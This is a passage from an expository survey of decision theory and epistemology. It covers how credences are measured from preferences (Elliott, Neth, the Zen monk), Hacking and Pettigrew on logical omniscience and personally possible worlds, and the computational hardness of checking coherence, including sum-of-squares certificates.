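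But the walker might overprice every bet of this kind, including bets on the coin, and pay 0.60 for either side. If they are indifferent between all four bets and their other comparisons meet the theorem's conditions, the theorem gives them a probability of 0.5 for rain, although a bookmaker can still sell them the Dutch book on the weather. This is possible because the conditions place almost no restriction on how an agent compares bets with cash. A defender could say that the walker's opinions about the weather are fine and only their prices are wrong. Anyone who thinks the walker's real credences were 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain will say that the method has hidden the fault in them.

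The theorem is also limited for agents who reason imperfectly, because it treats a claim as the set of states in which it is true and so gives every logical truth probability 1. The person who gives credence 0.1 to each possible value of a digit of pi cannot meet the theorem's conditions unless the modeller adds states in which mathematical facts are different. The people who rated "Republican lawyer" more probable than "lawyer" cannot meet them either, so modelling them requires a method that permits incoherent credences.

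### Measuring incoherent credences with gambles

Elliott's theorem keeps Ramsey's method but applies it only to gambles with two outcomes, one if some claim P is true and another if P is false. The method has three steps.

The first step is to find claims in which the agent has credence one half. Ann is offered two gambles. One gives her the weekend if P is true and nothing otherwise, and the other gives her the weekend if P is false and nothing otherwise. If she prefers the weekend to nothing but is indifferent between the gambles, she must consider P as likely as its negation. The claim that a coin will land heads will usually work, as long as she has no other interest in the toss.

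The next step uses these claims to compare differences in utility. Suppose there are four outcomes, A, B, C and D, and one gamble gives A on heads and D on tails, while another gives B on heads and C on tails. An agent with credence one half in heads likes the first gamble at least as much as the second exactly when

½u(A) + ½u(D) ≥ ½u(B) + ½u(C),

which is the same as u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D). Her choice therefore shows which difference is larger. If we set the weekend at 10 and nothing at 0, an outcome that she likes exactly as much as an even chance of the weekend has utility 5. An outcome she likes exactly as much as an even chance of that one has utility 2.5. If the comparisons meet certain conditions, including transitivity, they fix the whole scale apart from its zero point and unit. Ramsey's version implied that there could be no best or worst outcome, but Elliott's allows both.

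The last step is to apply Ramsey's formula. If Ann values the gamble on P at 7.5, three quarters of the way from the value of nothing to the value of the weekend, her credence in P is 0.75.

A prize's value can depend on the condition for getting it, as a picnic is worth less in the rain. Elliott therefore describes each outcome so that it implies that condition, for example "a picnic in the rain" instead of "a picnic". This helps only if the agent treats "a picnic in the rain" and "a picnic in the rain, and it rains" as the same outcome. One could require the agent to value any two logically equivalent outcomes equally, but it would be odd to assume flawless reasoning about outcomes while allowing the same agent's credences to show very poor reasoning.

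Elliott imposes the requirement only for a limited class of implications, which could be those the agent believes to hold, those it correctly recognises, or those obvious to any ordinary agent who considers them. If the agent believes that two claims imply each other, it must value them equally and value gambles on them equally. The theorem then gives the two claims the same credence. When the agent doesn't see that two claims are equivalent, it may have different credences in them.

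Otherwise the conditions hardly depend on the content of the claims. Elliott gives an example with credence 0.75 in P and 0.25 in "P or Q", although P entails "P or Q". The best outcome implies P, the worst implies that neither P nor Q is true, and the agent values a gamble on P more than a gamble on "P or Q". This violates the probability axioms in the same way as rating "Republican lawyer" more probable than "lawyer". The theorem allows this even when the agent sees the entailment, because the requirement covers only claims that imply *each other*. An extra condition could rule it out for implications that the agent sees.

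The theorem can also represent the person betting on pi. If they value a gamble on "the digit is 3" at one tenth of the way from the bad prize to the good one, their credence that the digit is 3 is 0.1, whether or not it is. Their credences in the ten digits may add up to 1, but the theorem doesn't require this.

The theorem still requires one part of the probability axioms, namely that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, because a gamble that gives the agent the weekend if P is true and nothing otherwise is the same gamble as one that gives nothing if not-P is true and the weekend otherwise. This rules out the walker with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, whose inconsistency is about as easy to notice as any could be. But the theorem allows other kinds of manifest inconsistency, so it does not separate the faults an agent could notice from those it couldn't.

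### When the fractions disagree

Elliott thinks the least plausible condition is that the value of a gamble on P must always lie at the same fraction of the distance between the values of its outcomes. Few people's preferences are precise enough to meet this condition. For example, if someone values a gamble on rain at three quarters of the way from nothing to a weekend, they must also value a gamble on rain between a cinema ticket and a concert at three quarters of the way from the ticket to the concert.

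Without this condition, the theorem gives a range. If one gamble on P lies halfway between its outcomes and another lies a quarter of the way, the range is from ¼ to ½. Adding a gamble that lies a third of the way would not change the range, but adding one that lies a fifth of the way would lower its bottom end to ⅕. The range is a limit on what the agent's credence could be, not the credence itself, and it applies if the agent comes close to maximising expected utility in these gambles.

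This version can represent the walker. They value a bet on rain at 0.6 of the way from the bad prize to the good one, which suggests a credence of 0.6 in rain. They value a bet on no rain just as highly, but that bet is also a gamble on rain with the prizes reversed, which suggests a credence of 0.4 in rain. The theorem therefore gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for rain, and the same for no rain. The true credences lie within those ranges. The width of the ranges indicates that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the credences or in how the walker values bets.

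Elliott can also weaken the condition that the agent's preferences are complete, but the agent's utilities then become ranges too. The theorem requires that the agent neither likes nor dislikes risk in two-outcome gambles, and this assumption is harder to remove. Elliott defends it partly by arguing that expected utility theory is often close to the truth for such simple choices, and that even the models psychologists design to fit people's departures from it closely resemble it. He also points out that the Allais case requires a lottery with three outcomes.

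But if caution explains Allais's preferences, it will also affect how people value two-outcome gambles, as it did when Ann valued an even chance of the weekend at 2.5. Cumulative prospect theory, which Elliott describes as widely considered the most accurate descriptive model, multiplies utilities by weights that combine a person's credences with their attitude to risk. A method that treats those weights as credences will not separate credences from attitudes to risk. Elliott proposes using the preferences that a cautious person *would* have if they were neutral about risk, but an observer has no direct way to find out what those are.

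### Choosing between the two methods

| | Neth | Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences used | Bets with the same good prize and the same bad prize | Outcomes, and gambles with any two of them |
| Rule the agent must follow there | Prefer the good prize on the likelier event | Maximise expected utility, with no liking or dislike of risk |
| What must be available | Events that divide into ever smaller cases; two outcomes are enough | Outcomes that allow comparisons of utility differences; claims with credence one half |
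| What it permits | Allais's preferences, dominated choices, most options incomparable | Missed implications, credences that violate most of the probability axioms, any preferences among gambles with more than two outcomes |
| What it excludes | Comparisons of likelihood that are incomplete, intransitive or not additive | Credences in a claim and its negation that do not add up to 1; in the full version, incomparable outcomes |
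| What it delivers | One probability function, no utilities | One credence per claim and a utility scale; ranges in the weaker versions |

Neth objects that Elliott's theorem does not explain how imperfect agents can have *probabilities*, because Elliott's credences need not be probabilities. This is correct, but it is a defect only for someone who wants to use probabilities. A modeller advising an investor who is cautious or makes mistakes with complicated lotteries should prefer Neth's method, because it separates opinions about likelihood from attitudes to risk. But Neth's method cannot test whether someone's credences are coherent, because it either fails or returns coherent credences. Elliott's method can reveal incoherence, as long as the person's attitude to risk doesn't distort the result.

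Elliott's method also needs more information at the start, because the modeller has to know which claims the agent has opinions about and which implications it believes. The second requirement comes close to assuming what the method is supposed to discover. Elliott suggests treating the agent's beliefs about implications as hypotheses to test. Someone who believes that P implies Q should value a gamble on P and a gamble on "P and Q" equally, so someone who values them differently probably doesn't believe that P implies Q. If several hypotheses pass the test, the modeller can assume that the agent is usually right about what implies what. Using only obvious implications would avoid the problem, but nobody has a precise definition of "obvious", and so few implications might qualify that there would be too few gambles to measure anything.

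### The monk who is indifferent to everything

Both theorems require the agent to prefer some outcome to another. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who doesn't. He is confident that Mount Everest stands across the valley and that K2 does not, but he is indifferent among all things, so he never prefers taking a bet to refusing it. If such a monk is possible, credences cannot simply be preferences.

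On the view Neth calls constructivism, saying that Ann has credence 0.3 in rain is just a way to describe her preferences. The conditions of a theorem are then conditions for having credences, and the monk has no credences. On the realist view, credences exist independently and preferences only help us measure them. The monk may then have many opinions that nobody can discover from his choices.

The realist view explains several conditions better. A person can have an opinion about rain without dividing the possibilities into thousands of tiny cases, but measuring that opinion to three decimal places would need them. Neth favours a mixture of the two views, on which comparisons of likelihood are real states of mind and the numbers describe them. An agent with too few events still has the comparisons, but many sets of numbers fit them equally well.

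Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, argues that the monk, who has credences but no preferences, refutes only the claim that an agent's actual preferences always settle its credences. Declaring him impossible would not save that claim, because it also fails for some agents who have preferences. Suppose two people care about a single prize and can bet only on rain or no rain. One has credence 0.6 in rain and the other 0.7. Both prefer to bet on rain, and their other preferences are also the same.

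Elliott also doubts that Ramsey or Savage made the claim. Ramsey called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", which suggests that the belief exists first and then influences what the person prefers. Savage allowed that people who broke his axioms could still have credences. Both were describing how to measure the credences of agents with rich and orderly preferences, which the monk lacks.

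Elliott's own proposal keeps a close tie between credences and preferences, but includes the preferences an agent would have if it wanted different things. Suppose one monk has credence 0.3 in rain and another has 0.6. If both came to share Ann's taste for weekends by the sea and valued some other prize at 4, the first would prefer that prize to a bet on rain, which would be worth 3 to him, while the second would prefer the bet, which would be worth 6 to him. On this proposal, the monks' credences differ because their preferences would differ if they had these desires, even if neither ever wants anything.

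David Lewis had already suggested looking at how preferences would change if the agent received new evidence. That doesn't help here, since a monk who wants nothing will want nothing whatever he learns. Elliott instead considers changes in desire, using the example of a transparent robot that has one compartment for its beliefs and another for its desires. Observers can work out how the robot would behave if they kept its beliefs fixed and changed its desires. Two belief settings may produce the same behaviour with the robot's present desires, but they will produce different behaviour with some other desires.

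People don't have such convenient compartments, and Elliott expects any decision theory to fit a human mind only roughly. No one can give a real monk a new desire and be sure that his beliefs will stay the same. If he came to care about weekends by the sea, he might also start paying more attention to the weather. The proposal therefore gives a plausible account of what makes the monk's credences what they are, but it is of little use for measuring them.

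Credences also respond to perception and reasoning, which Elliott gives as a reason to doubt that preferences could ever fully determine them. If an observer knew that one monk had been watching storm clouds for an hour and that the other had just woken in a windowless cell, the observer would have some evidence about what each monk believed without offering either a bet.

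## Checking degrees of belief against what the agent has ruled out

After estimating someone's credences, a modeller next judges whether those credences are rational. The standard arguments count only logically possible cases, so by their standard the person betting on a remote digit of pi is irrational. Ian Hacking's more lenient 1967 test also counts cases that are logically impossible but that the person has not yet ruled out.

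### Bets have to be settled

Hacking's paper, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, relies on the fact that a bet pays only when somebody learns the result. Two people who bet on an unproved theorem exchange no money until someone proves or refutes it. If nobody can tell that a set of bets is certain to lose, the certainty of losing does the bettor no harm and is no evidence of irrationality.

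He compares a man guessing at products of binary numbers with a newcomer guessing at stops on the London Underground. The product of 1011 and 1101, for example, is 10001111, which follows from rules of arithmetic that the man knows. The order of the stops depends on where engineers dug the tunnels. The standard theory therefore requires the man to be certain of the right product, but lets the newcomer spread credence over several stations. Yet the two are in much the same position. Each could get the answer with some effort, one by multiplying and the other by looking at a map, and neither is foolish to guess in the meantime.

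Hacking therefore ties the axioms to what the agent knows. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) states the proposal as two rules. If an agent knows that a claim is a logical truth, her credence in it must be 1. If she knows that two claims exclude each other, her credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of her credences in each.

### Averaging over the open cases

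Richard Pettigrew generalizes this idea into a requirement he calls Personal Probabilism. A *world* here is any assignment of true or false to each claim the agent has an opinion about, including assignments that break the laws of logic. The personally possible worlds are those the agent has not yet ruled out.

The agent's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in the personally possible worlds, with true counting as 1 and false as 0. To check this, we look for nonnegative weights on those worlds that sum to 1 and make the credence in each claim equal to the total weight of the worlds where that claim is true. If no such weights exist, the agent fails the requirement.

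The Dutch book argument supports exactly this requirement. If the credences pass, each bet's average payout under those weights equals its price, so any set of bets has an average gain of zero. A set that lost money in every world would have a negative average gain, so no such set exists.

Now suppose the credences fail this check. We can plot each world as a point, with one coordinate for each claim. The weighted averages of these points fill a solid shape with the worlds at its corners, and the agent's credences lie outside it. A flat surface therefore separates the credences from the shape, and the surface's slope gives the stakes for a set of bets that lose in every world. The credences are also accuracy dominated on the squared measure, because the nearest point of the shape is closer to every corner than they are.

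Neither argument depends on which worlds are on the list. Both yield the probability axioms if the list contains exactly the logically possible worlds, and a weaker requirement if it contains more. In the second case they establish nothing stronger, because credences that meet the weaker requirement have neither defect relative to that list.

Pettigrew chooses the list by asking what it would be fair to blame an agent for. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to choose anything except what in fact turns out best, which confuses bad luck with bad judgement. Counting only the worlds that are possible given what things really are would also be unfair. George Orwell was Eric Blair, so no such world has Orwell without Blair, and a reader who had never heard the name Blair would count as irrational for doubting that the two were the same man. Counting only the logically possible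 worlds has the same fault, because it excludes cases that the agent has had no chance to exclude. It is fair, however, to blame an agent for choosing an option that is worse in every case the agent still regards as open, since the agent can see from its own position that it should choose something else.

### A student and Peirce's law

A first-year logic student is looking at Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The arrow means "if … then", and a conditional counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The formula is a tautology, but few people can see this at a glance.

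If the student understands negation but has not yet worked anything out, two worlds are open to her. In one the law is true and its negation false, and in the other the reverse holds. Credences of 0.7 in the law and 0.3 in its negation pass, because weighting the two worlds 0.7 and 0.3 produces them. Credences of 0.7 in both fail, because no weights that add up to 1 produce them. Like the walker's 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, they expose her to a Dutch book and are accuracy dominated.

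She then draws up the truth table. Suppose she began with credence 0.7 in the law and spread the other 0.3 evenly over four ways it could fail, one for each row. As each row comes out true, she rules out the failure for that row and rescales her remaining credences.

| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | Peirce's law | Her credence after this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | 0.7 / 0.925 = 0.76 |
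| true | false | false | true | true | 0.7 / 0.85 = 0.82 |
| false | true | true | false | true | 0.7 / 0.775 = 0.90 |
| false | false | true | false | true | 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 |

At the end, she has ruled out every world but one, so only credences of 1 and 0 pass the check. If she will still pay only 0.70 for a bet on the law, she can be criticized, although the same price was fine ten minutes earlier.

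### Updating on a logical fact

The student's rescaling is conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, the new credence in a claim is the old credence that the claim and the evidence are both true, divided by the old credence in the evidence. The rule works here because she already had a credence in each way the law could fail.

People also learn logical facts that they had no opinion about. A mathematician has credence 0.8 in one conjecture and 0.6 in another, and is about to find out whether the two stand or fall together, a question she had never considered. Pettigrew's rule for such cases is called superconditioning. She has to find weights for the open worlds that yield her old credences, drop the worlds she has ruled out, and rescale what remains. If a is the weight on both conjectures being true, the weights are:

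| | Second true | Second false |
|---|---|---|
| First true | a | 0.8 − a |
| First false | 0.6 − a | a − 0.4 |

No weight can be negative, so a lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the conjectures are either both true or both false, two worlds remain, and her new credence in each conjecture is a / (2a − 0.4). This falls from 1 when a is 0.4 to 0.75 when a is 0.6, so the rule permits any credence from 0.75 to 1. It does not permit splitting the difference at 0.7, which may seem the most natural compromise.

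If she plans to split the difference, a bookmaker can sell her a £100 bet on the first conjecture for £80 and a £50 bet on the second for £30. If she finds that the conjectures have the same truth value, the bookmaker buys a £145 bet on the first from her at her new price, £101.50. She then loses £3.50 if both are true and £8.50 if both are false. If they have different truth values, exactly one is true, and she gets back only £100 or £50 of the £110 she paid. She therefore loses in every world she hadn't ruled out at the start.

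Logical learning matters in science too. When Einstein worked out his equations for gravity, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts by more than Newton's theory predicted. The shift seemed to support Einstein's theory, but conditionalizing on something you are already certain of changes nothing. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, suggests that the support came from learning that the theory *entails* the shift, and so lets a scientist have a credence in that entailment. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 that the theory is true and entails the shift, 0.1 that it is true but doesn't entail the shift, and 0.1 that it is false but entails the shift. The physicist's credence in the theory is then 0.3, and learning that the theory entails the shift raises it to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

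The same discovery would lower that credence with different starting numbers, so Garber's model allows the right result but does not guarantee it. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence and sees no need to leave the classical theory. Even if he is right about Mercury, credences in entailments are still useful for describing someone who is unsure what follows from what.

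Garber's scientist is unsure what follows by classical logic but does not doubt that logic. Williams, in *Rational Illogicality*, considers someone who does doubt it. The doubt can come from a sentence L, which is "L is not true." If L is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is, so each half of "L or not L" leads to a contradiction. Some philosophers respond by denying that "L or not L" is a logical truth. A person who has studied the arguments and can't decide might reasonably have a credence below 1 in it, though it has the form of one of the simplest tautologies. Like Garber, Williams therefore replaces logically possible worlds. He uses worlds that are possible by the agent's own lights, and calls the result doxastic probabilism. If he is right, we can't conclude that everyone ought to be certain of a logical truth just because it is short.

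### When ignorance deserves criticism

A student who never draws up the truth table can keep her degree of belief of 0.7 indefinitely without violating Personal Probabilism. Hacking saw that his proposal might seem to excuse people from thinking. He wrote that the classical theory uses the threat of a Dutch book to make them reason, but that there may be a better way to do so.

His stronger argument relied on a theorem that I. J. Good published in the same year, though Savage seems to have known the result by 1954. According to the theorem, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before making a decision, and expects to do better if the information might change its choice. This is because it can still choose whatever it would have chosen without the information, and can also switch when switching is better.

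Reasoning takes time, but we can also use the theorem to calculate how much logical information is worth. Suppose an exam offers the student ten marks for saying correctly whether Peirce's law is a tautology. If she answers "yes" without working it out, she expects 7 marks. If she draws up the truth table first, she expects 10. The table is worth 3 marks to her, so she deserves criticism for skipping it unless she could use the time to earn at least 3 marks elsewhere. With a credence of 0.99, the table would be worth only a tenth of a mark, and she could sensibly move on.

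Sometimes an agent's credences fit many sets of weights, which give different values to the same piece of reasoning. Pettigrew's condition for criticism is then that the reasoning would be worth doing on every set. He also gives an accuracy version. The student with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 expects an inaccuracy of 0.42 on the squared measure, and completing the truth table would reduce it to 0. But to compare that gain with ten minutes of work, she needs a way to weigh accuracy against time.

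This account explains why the same ignorance can be worse in one person than in another. A teacher who has proved a law a hundred times can check it almost instantly and has no excuse for doubting it, while a beginner might need half an hour to check it. The account also doesn't have to divide contradictions into blatant and subtle ones, a division that caused Hoek much trouble.

But Good's theorem values reasoning by the agent's own credences, so it is less useful against people who are sure and wrong than against people who are unsure and lazy. A student who has done no work and has credence 0.001 in Peirce's law will answer "no", and expects to gain only a hundredth of a mark from doing the truth table. She has ruled out neither world, so her credences pass the test, and her misplaced confidence makes checking seem pointless to her.

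### An agent that has ruled out nothing

Suppose someone has credences in A, B and C, where C is a long formula equivalent to "A or B". If they have worked out nothing about how the three are related, they have not ruled out any of the eight combinations of truth and falsehood. Every assignment of credences from 0 to 1 is a weighted average of those eight combinations, so it passes the check, even 0.9 in A and 0.1 in C.

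The axioms constrain the person's credences more as the person reasons. Once they see that C is equivalent to "A or B", their credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. Once they also see that A and B exclude each other, their credence in C must equal that sum.

Dogramaci thinks a norm of this kind never rules anything out. His target is Williams's version, in which the open worlds are the ones that might be actual as far as the agent is concerned. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in rain, 0.5 in snow and 0.75 in "rain or snow". This would be a mistake if they thought that rain and snow excluded each other. But we can always say instead that they think it might both rain and snow, and give that case a weight of 0.25. Dogramaci holds that this is always the better description, because attributing an extra possibility has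 no downside for an interpreter. Even the walker with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the clearest example of manifest inconsistency, would then satisfy the norm by giving a weight of 0.2 to a world where it both rains and doesn't.

Williams suggests two replies. Perhaps the worlds open to someone depend on what they have reason to consider open, or perhaps anyone who accepts a logic excludes the worlds that violate it, whatever they say. Williams concedes that, on the second reply, anyone who accepted classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would again have to be confident of Fermat's last theorem.

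Pettigrew answers that Dogramaci's inference is invalid, because even if there is no single claim of which *everybody* must be certain, it doesn't follow that nobody must be certain of anything. Ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate mental processes, and one normally drives the other, but doesn't always. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and if some lapse leaves the teacher with credence 0.5 in the formula, the teacher violates the norm.

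This shows that an agent can violate the norm, but someone applying it also needs to be able to tell when an agent has. Credences alone can't show this, for Dogramaci's reason, but other evidence can. Suppose the student has filled in four rows of "true", written "tautology" underneath and then offered to sell a bet on the law for 0.70. It would be perverse to insist that she thinks the law might be false. The norm is therefore much easier to apply to an agent whose reasoning leaves a record than to one that only places bets.

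### What an ordinary reasoner can reach

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, complain that Hacking's agents show no sign of logical competence. Hacking refused to require that agents know even the simplest consequences of what they know, because such requirements soon lead back to omniscience. Ellery Eells objected that people then count as rational however glaring their incoherence, as long as they are unaware of it. Garber's theory, by contrast, demands too much, because it requires full coherence within the language of a particular problem, and even a language with a few basic sentences contains tautologies too long for anyone to recognise.

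Skipper and Bjerring show that we can't find a stable compromise by excluding only the worlds that break some *obvious* rule. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so a world that breaks no obvious rule breaks no rule at all. Hoek faced the same problem with direct consequences.

This also affects the student, who knows when a conditional is false. If that knowledge ruled out every world in which any conditional broke the rule, it would rule out every world where Peirce's law is false, and she would have to be certain of the law before drawing any rows of the truth table. Pettigrew says that an agent cannot rule out all the worlds where a claim is false without realising it. That is true only if understanding a general rule doesn't rule out worlds until the agent applies the rule to particular sentences. How far an agent has applied its rules is then a fact about its past reasoning, which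 the theory does not address.

Skipper and Bjerring leave the agent's present credences unconstrained and describe what it can reach in n steps of inference. If "rain or snow" follows from "rain" in one step, an agent with credence 0.7 in rain can reach a credence of at least 0.7 in "rain or snow" in one step of reasoning. An agent limited to one step cannot get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A, which takes two. The limit works because two inferences that each fall within it can together exceed it. B may be within one step of A, and C within one step of B, while C is out of reach from A. Tests defined by computing power are based on the same idea.

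Franz Berto and Mark Jago objected that this describes what agents *can* infer, not what they *should*. Skipper and Bjerring reply that no formal theory should prescribe which inferences to make, because anyone who made every inference within reach would fill their mind with trivia. They seem right to reject a blanket demand to make every such inference, but a modeller who wants to criticise an agent needs a standard for which inferences the agent should have made. Good's theorem could provide one by picking out the reachable inferences that are worth the effort.

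### Rules for reasoning

Dogramaci keeps Hacking's link to knowledge but replaces what you know with what you are *in a position* to know. Otherwise you could escape every requirement by refusing to draw conclusions. You are in a position to know what follows from your knowledge by a simple step, but not Fermat's last theorem unless you have a proof. He also takes from Gilbert Harman the idea that you are required to have an opinion only on matters that interest you or ought to, so knowing that birds fly doesn't require you to infer that either birds fly or the moon is cheese.

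Dogramaci's rules concern how people revise their credences as well as which credences they end up with. If you are considering a claim and evidence that puts you in a position to know it, you must adopt credence 1 *on the basis of* that evidence. If you can know that exactly one of several claims is true, you must revise your credences in them on that basis until they add up to 1. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed the murder should have credences in the two that add up to 1. A detective whose credences add up to 1 only because of a lucky arithmetic error would satisfy the probability axioms but not Dogramaci's rule.

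By these rules, the walker who has credence 0.6 in each of the two claims has made a mistake, since anyone who considers them can know that exactly one is true. The student has made no mistake until she has the truth table in front of her. These verdicts are right, and we can reach them without listing the worlds open to each agent. But "simple step" has no definition beyond a list of familiar rules, and much depends on what someone *ought* to be considering. If someone who ought to care about a theorem also ought to consider each line of its proof, the requirements multiply again. The rule about credence 1 is also harsh. Dogramaci accepts having credence 1 that he has hands, and on the usual link between credences and bets, he should then stake his house on it to win a penny.

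### Choosing the worlds

In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani doubts that arguments from sure loss can justify any of these standards, because "guaranteed to lose" has too many meanings. One common reading considers only the worlds where the agent has the credences it actually has. On that reading, someone who has credence 0.5 in a claim, but is only 0.9 confident that they do, is open to a Dutch book. They will sell for 0.90 a bet that pays 1 if their credence in the claim is 0.5, and they lose 0.10 in every world considered. Most people would not call such a person irrational for lacking perfect self-knowledge.

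Mahtani considers three ways to deal with the variety of readings. We could combine them, but if an agent is irrational whenever it fails on any reading, then everyone who isn't omniscient is irrational, because on one possible reading only the actual world counts. If an agent is irrational only when it fails on every reading, then nobody is irrational. We could instead accept every reading, each with its own sense of "irrational", but the word would then mean very little. Or we could select one reading, but Mahtani objects that people select it by looking at which agents it classes as irrational, so the argument cannot persuade anyone who disagrees about those agents.

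Pettigrew does offer a reason that doesn't start from the verdicts, namely that being rational means doing as well as you can from your own limited perspective. Someone who thinks rationality is obedience to logic will reject that starting point, and theorems about bets won't change their mind, so Mahtani is right to that extent. But anyone who already judges agents by what they could have noticed has a reason to count the personally possible worlds, and can then use the theorems to identify exactly which credences to criticise.

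### Omniscience as an ideal

Many defenders of the probability axioms reply that logical omniscience is an ideal that people only approach. David Christensen supports this with the example of two people, Kelly and Cherry, who both believe that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly also believes that she is near one, while Cherry has no idea where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly, so missing a consequence of your beliefs is a different kind of failure from missing a fact. Christensen argues that someone who never made a mistake like Kelly's would be logically omniscient. He compares this ideal to perfect chess, which no human plays but which we still use to judge players.

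Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake more simply, by saying that she ought to care whether she is in danger. Nobody has to care about most theorems. A chess player also has to move each turn, whereas a thinker can leave a question alone. "Ideal" can mean free of limits, like a physicist's frictionless surface, or free of faults. An agent without faults would follow every norm of rationality but could still be slow and forgetful, because no such norm requires calculating faster.

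Logical omniscience is the right standard for at least one possible agent, whose thinking takes no time and whose memory has no limit. Clutter would do this agent no harm, and the accuracy version of Good's theorem would favour working out every logical truth. The agent might still have to travel to London to learn the order of the Underground stops, but it could not be ignorant of binary multiplication.

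People don't necessarily do better the closer they come to this agent. A student who spent her exam deriving thousands of trivial disjunctions would fail, even though she would be certain of far more logical truths than her classmates.

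## Checking for losses that a limited reasoner could find

Hacking's test depends on what an agent has already ruled out, which its credences don't reveal. Another approach sets a limit on computation and counts an agent as irrational only if a reasoner within that limit could find bets that exploit the agent. This approach doesn't require knowing the agent's history, but someone has to choose the limit.

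### Why coherence is hard to check

Suppose an agent states its credences in several claims built from n basic claims with "and", "or" and "not". The basic claims can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations. As in Pettigrew's check, the credences are coherent if some weighting of those combinations produces them. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether such a weighting exists "probabilistic satisfiability". George Boole first posed the problem. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) points out that, by de Finetti's theorem, solving it also settles whether the agent is open to a Dutch book.

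Deciding whether an agent's credences are coherent is NP-complete, which means that a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. The evidence here is a short list of weights. If credences in k claims are coherent, some weighting that shows this uses at most k + 1 of the possible combinations of truth values, and anyone can check it with a few sums. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) shows why finding the weights is hard by setting every credence to 1. The problem then becomes whether all the claims can be true together, which is the standard example of a hard problem. Checking a bookmaker's proposed bets can take longer, because confirming that they always lose may mean going through all 2ⁿ combinations.

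In 1988, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed that checking whether credences are coherent can be hard even when the underlying logic is easy. A computer can quickly tell whether a thousand claims of the form "Ann or Bob is coming" or "Bob is coming or Cat isn't" can all be true. But if an agent has credence 0.9 in each claim, the expected number of true claims is 900, so the agent is coherent only if at least 900 can be true together. Finding the largest number of such claims that can be true together is hard.

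These results concern the hardest cases. Programs for the problem exist, and a computer can list all 4,096 true-or-false combinations of a dozen basic claims in an instant. In general, though, obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that we can't expect a limited reasoner's estimates to obey them.

### Gambles certified by squares

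Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, consider gambles whose payment depends on unknown numbers such as x and y, with negative payments as losses. Full coherence requires an agent to accept every gamble that never loses and reject every gamble that always loses. But when the payment is a polynomial in several unknowns, deciding whether it ever falls below zero is NP-hard.

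Sometimes there is an easy way to tell. The gamble that pays ¼ − x(1 − x) never loses, because it equals (x − ½)², and no square is negative. A longer example is

4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴ = (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)².

A computer can find such a sum of squares, or show that none exists, in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require an agent to accept only gambles that it can certify in this way, and to reject a sure loss only if the opposite gamble has such a certificate. The agent must still accept any sum or positive multiple of gambles that it accepts.

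Some gambles never lose but have no certificate. The best-known example is the Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². The average of three nonnegative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. For x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1, that cube root is x²y², so their sum is at least 3x²y² and the gamble never loses.

Suppose the gamble were a sum of squares. It has degree six, so the polynomials being squared would have degree at most three. The gamble pays exactly 1 whenever x or y is 0, so none of these polynomials can contain a power of x alone or a power of y alone. Each must therefore have the form a + bxy + cx²y + dxy². The x²y² term in its square is b²x²y², and b² is never negative, so no sum of such squares can contain the term −3x²y².

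An agent may therefore refuse the Motzkin gamble, which seems forgivable because it pays nothing when x and y are both 1. But Benavoli and colleagues use a similar gamble, with −x²y² in place of −3x²y², that always pays at least 26/27, or about 0.96. By the same argument, it has no certificate, so the agent may turn down this sure gain and may even accept the opposite gamble, which loses at least 0.96 whatever happens. Adding a million to the payment wouldn't provide a certificate, because that changes only the constant term.

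Such an agent's valuations may not correspond to any probabilities. In one example, the agent values a payment of x²y² at 66 and payments of x⁴y² and x²y⁴ at 17 each, so it values the gamble 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y² at 1 + 17 + 17 − 66 = −31. These values pass the weaker test, but they can be averages over outcomes only if some outcomes have negative probability.

The test becomes stricter as the agent uses polynomials of higher degree, provided that the unknowns lie in a bounded region. Suppose the agent knows that x is between 0 and 1. At the lowest level it can use squares of degree two, plus fixed positive multiples of x and 1 − x. It then cannot certify that x² is at most 1, and may pay 100 for a gamble that pays x². At the next level it can also multiply x and 1 − x by squares, and finds that

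1 − x² = (1 − x) + (1 − x)²x + x²(1 − x).

No term on the right is negative, so paying 100 is now a loss the agent must recognise. Benavoli and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the region, the bounds on a gamble's value approach those of full coherence as the degree grows. A low degree is sometimes enough to match the full theory, as it was when they used the prices of 22 options on the S&P 500 share index to bound the probability that the index would end above a given level.

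The weakness of this standard is that it recognises only one kind of proof. The argument from averages takes two lines and a good school pupil could follow it, but an agent that knows the argument is still allowed to refuse the Motzkin gamble. The standard suits a computer program that relies on sums of squares better than it suits a person.

### A fixed number of case splits

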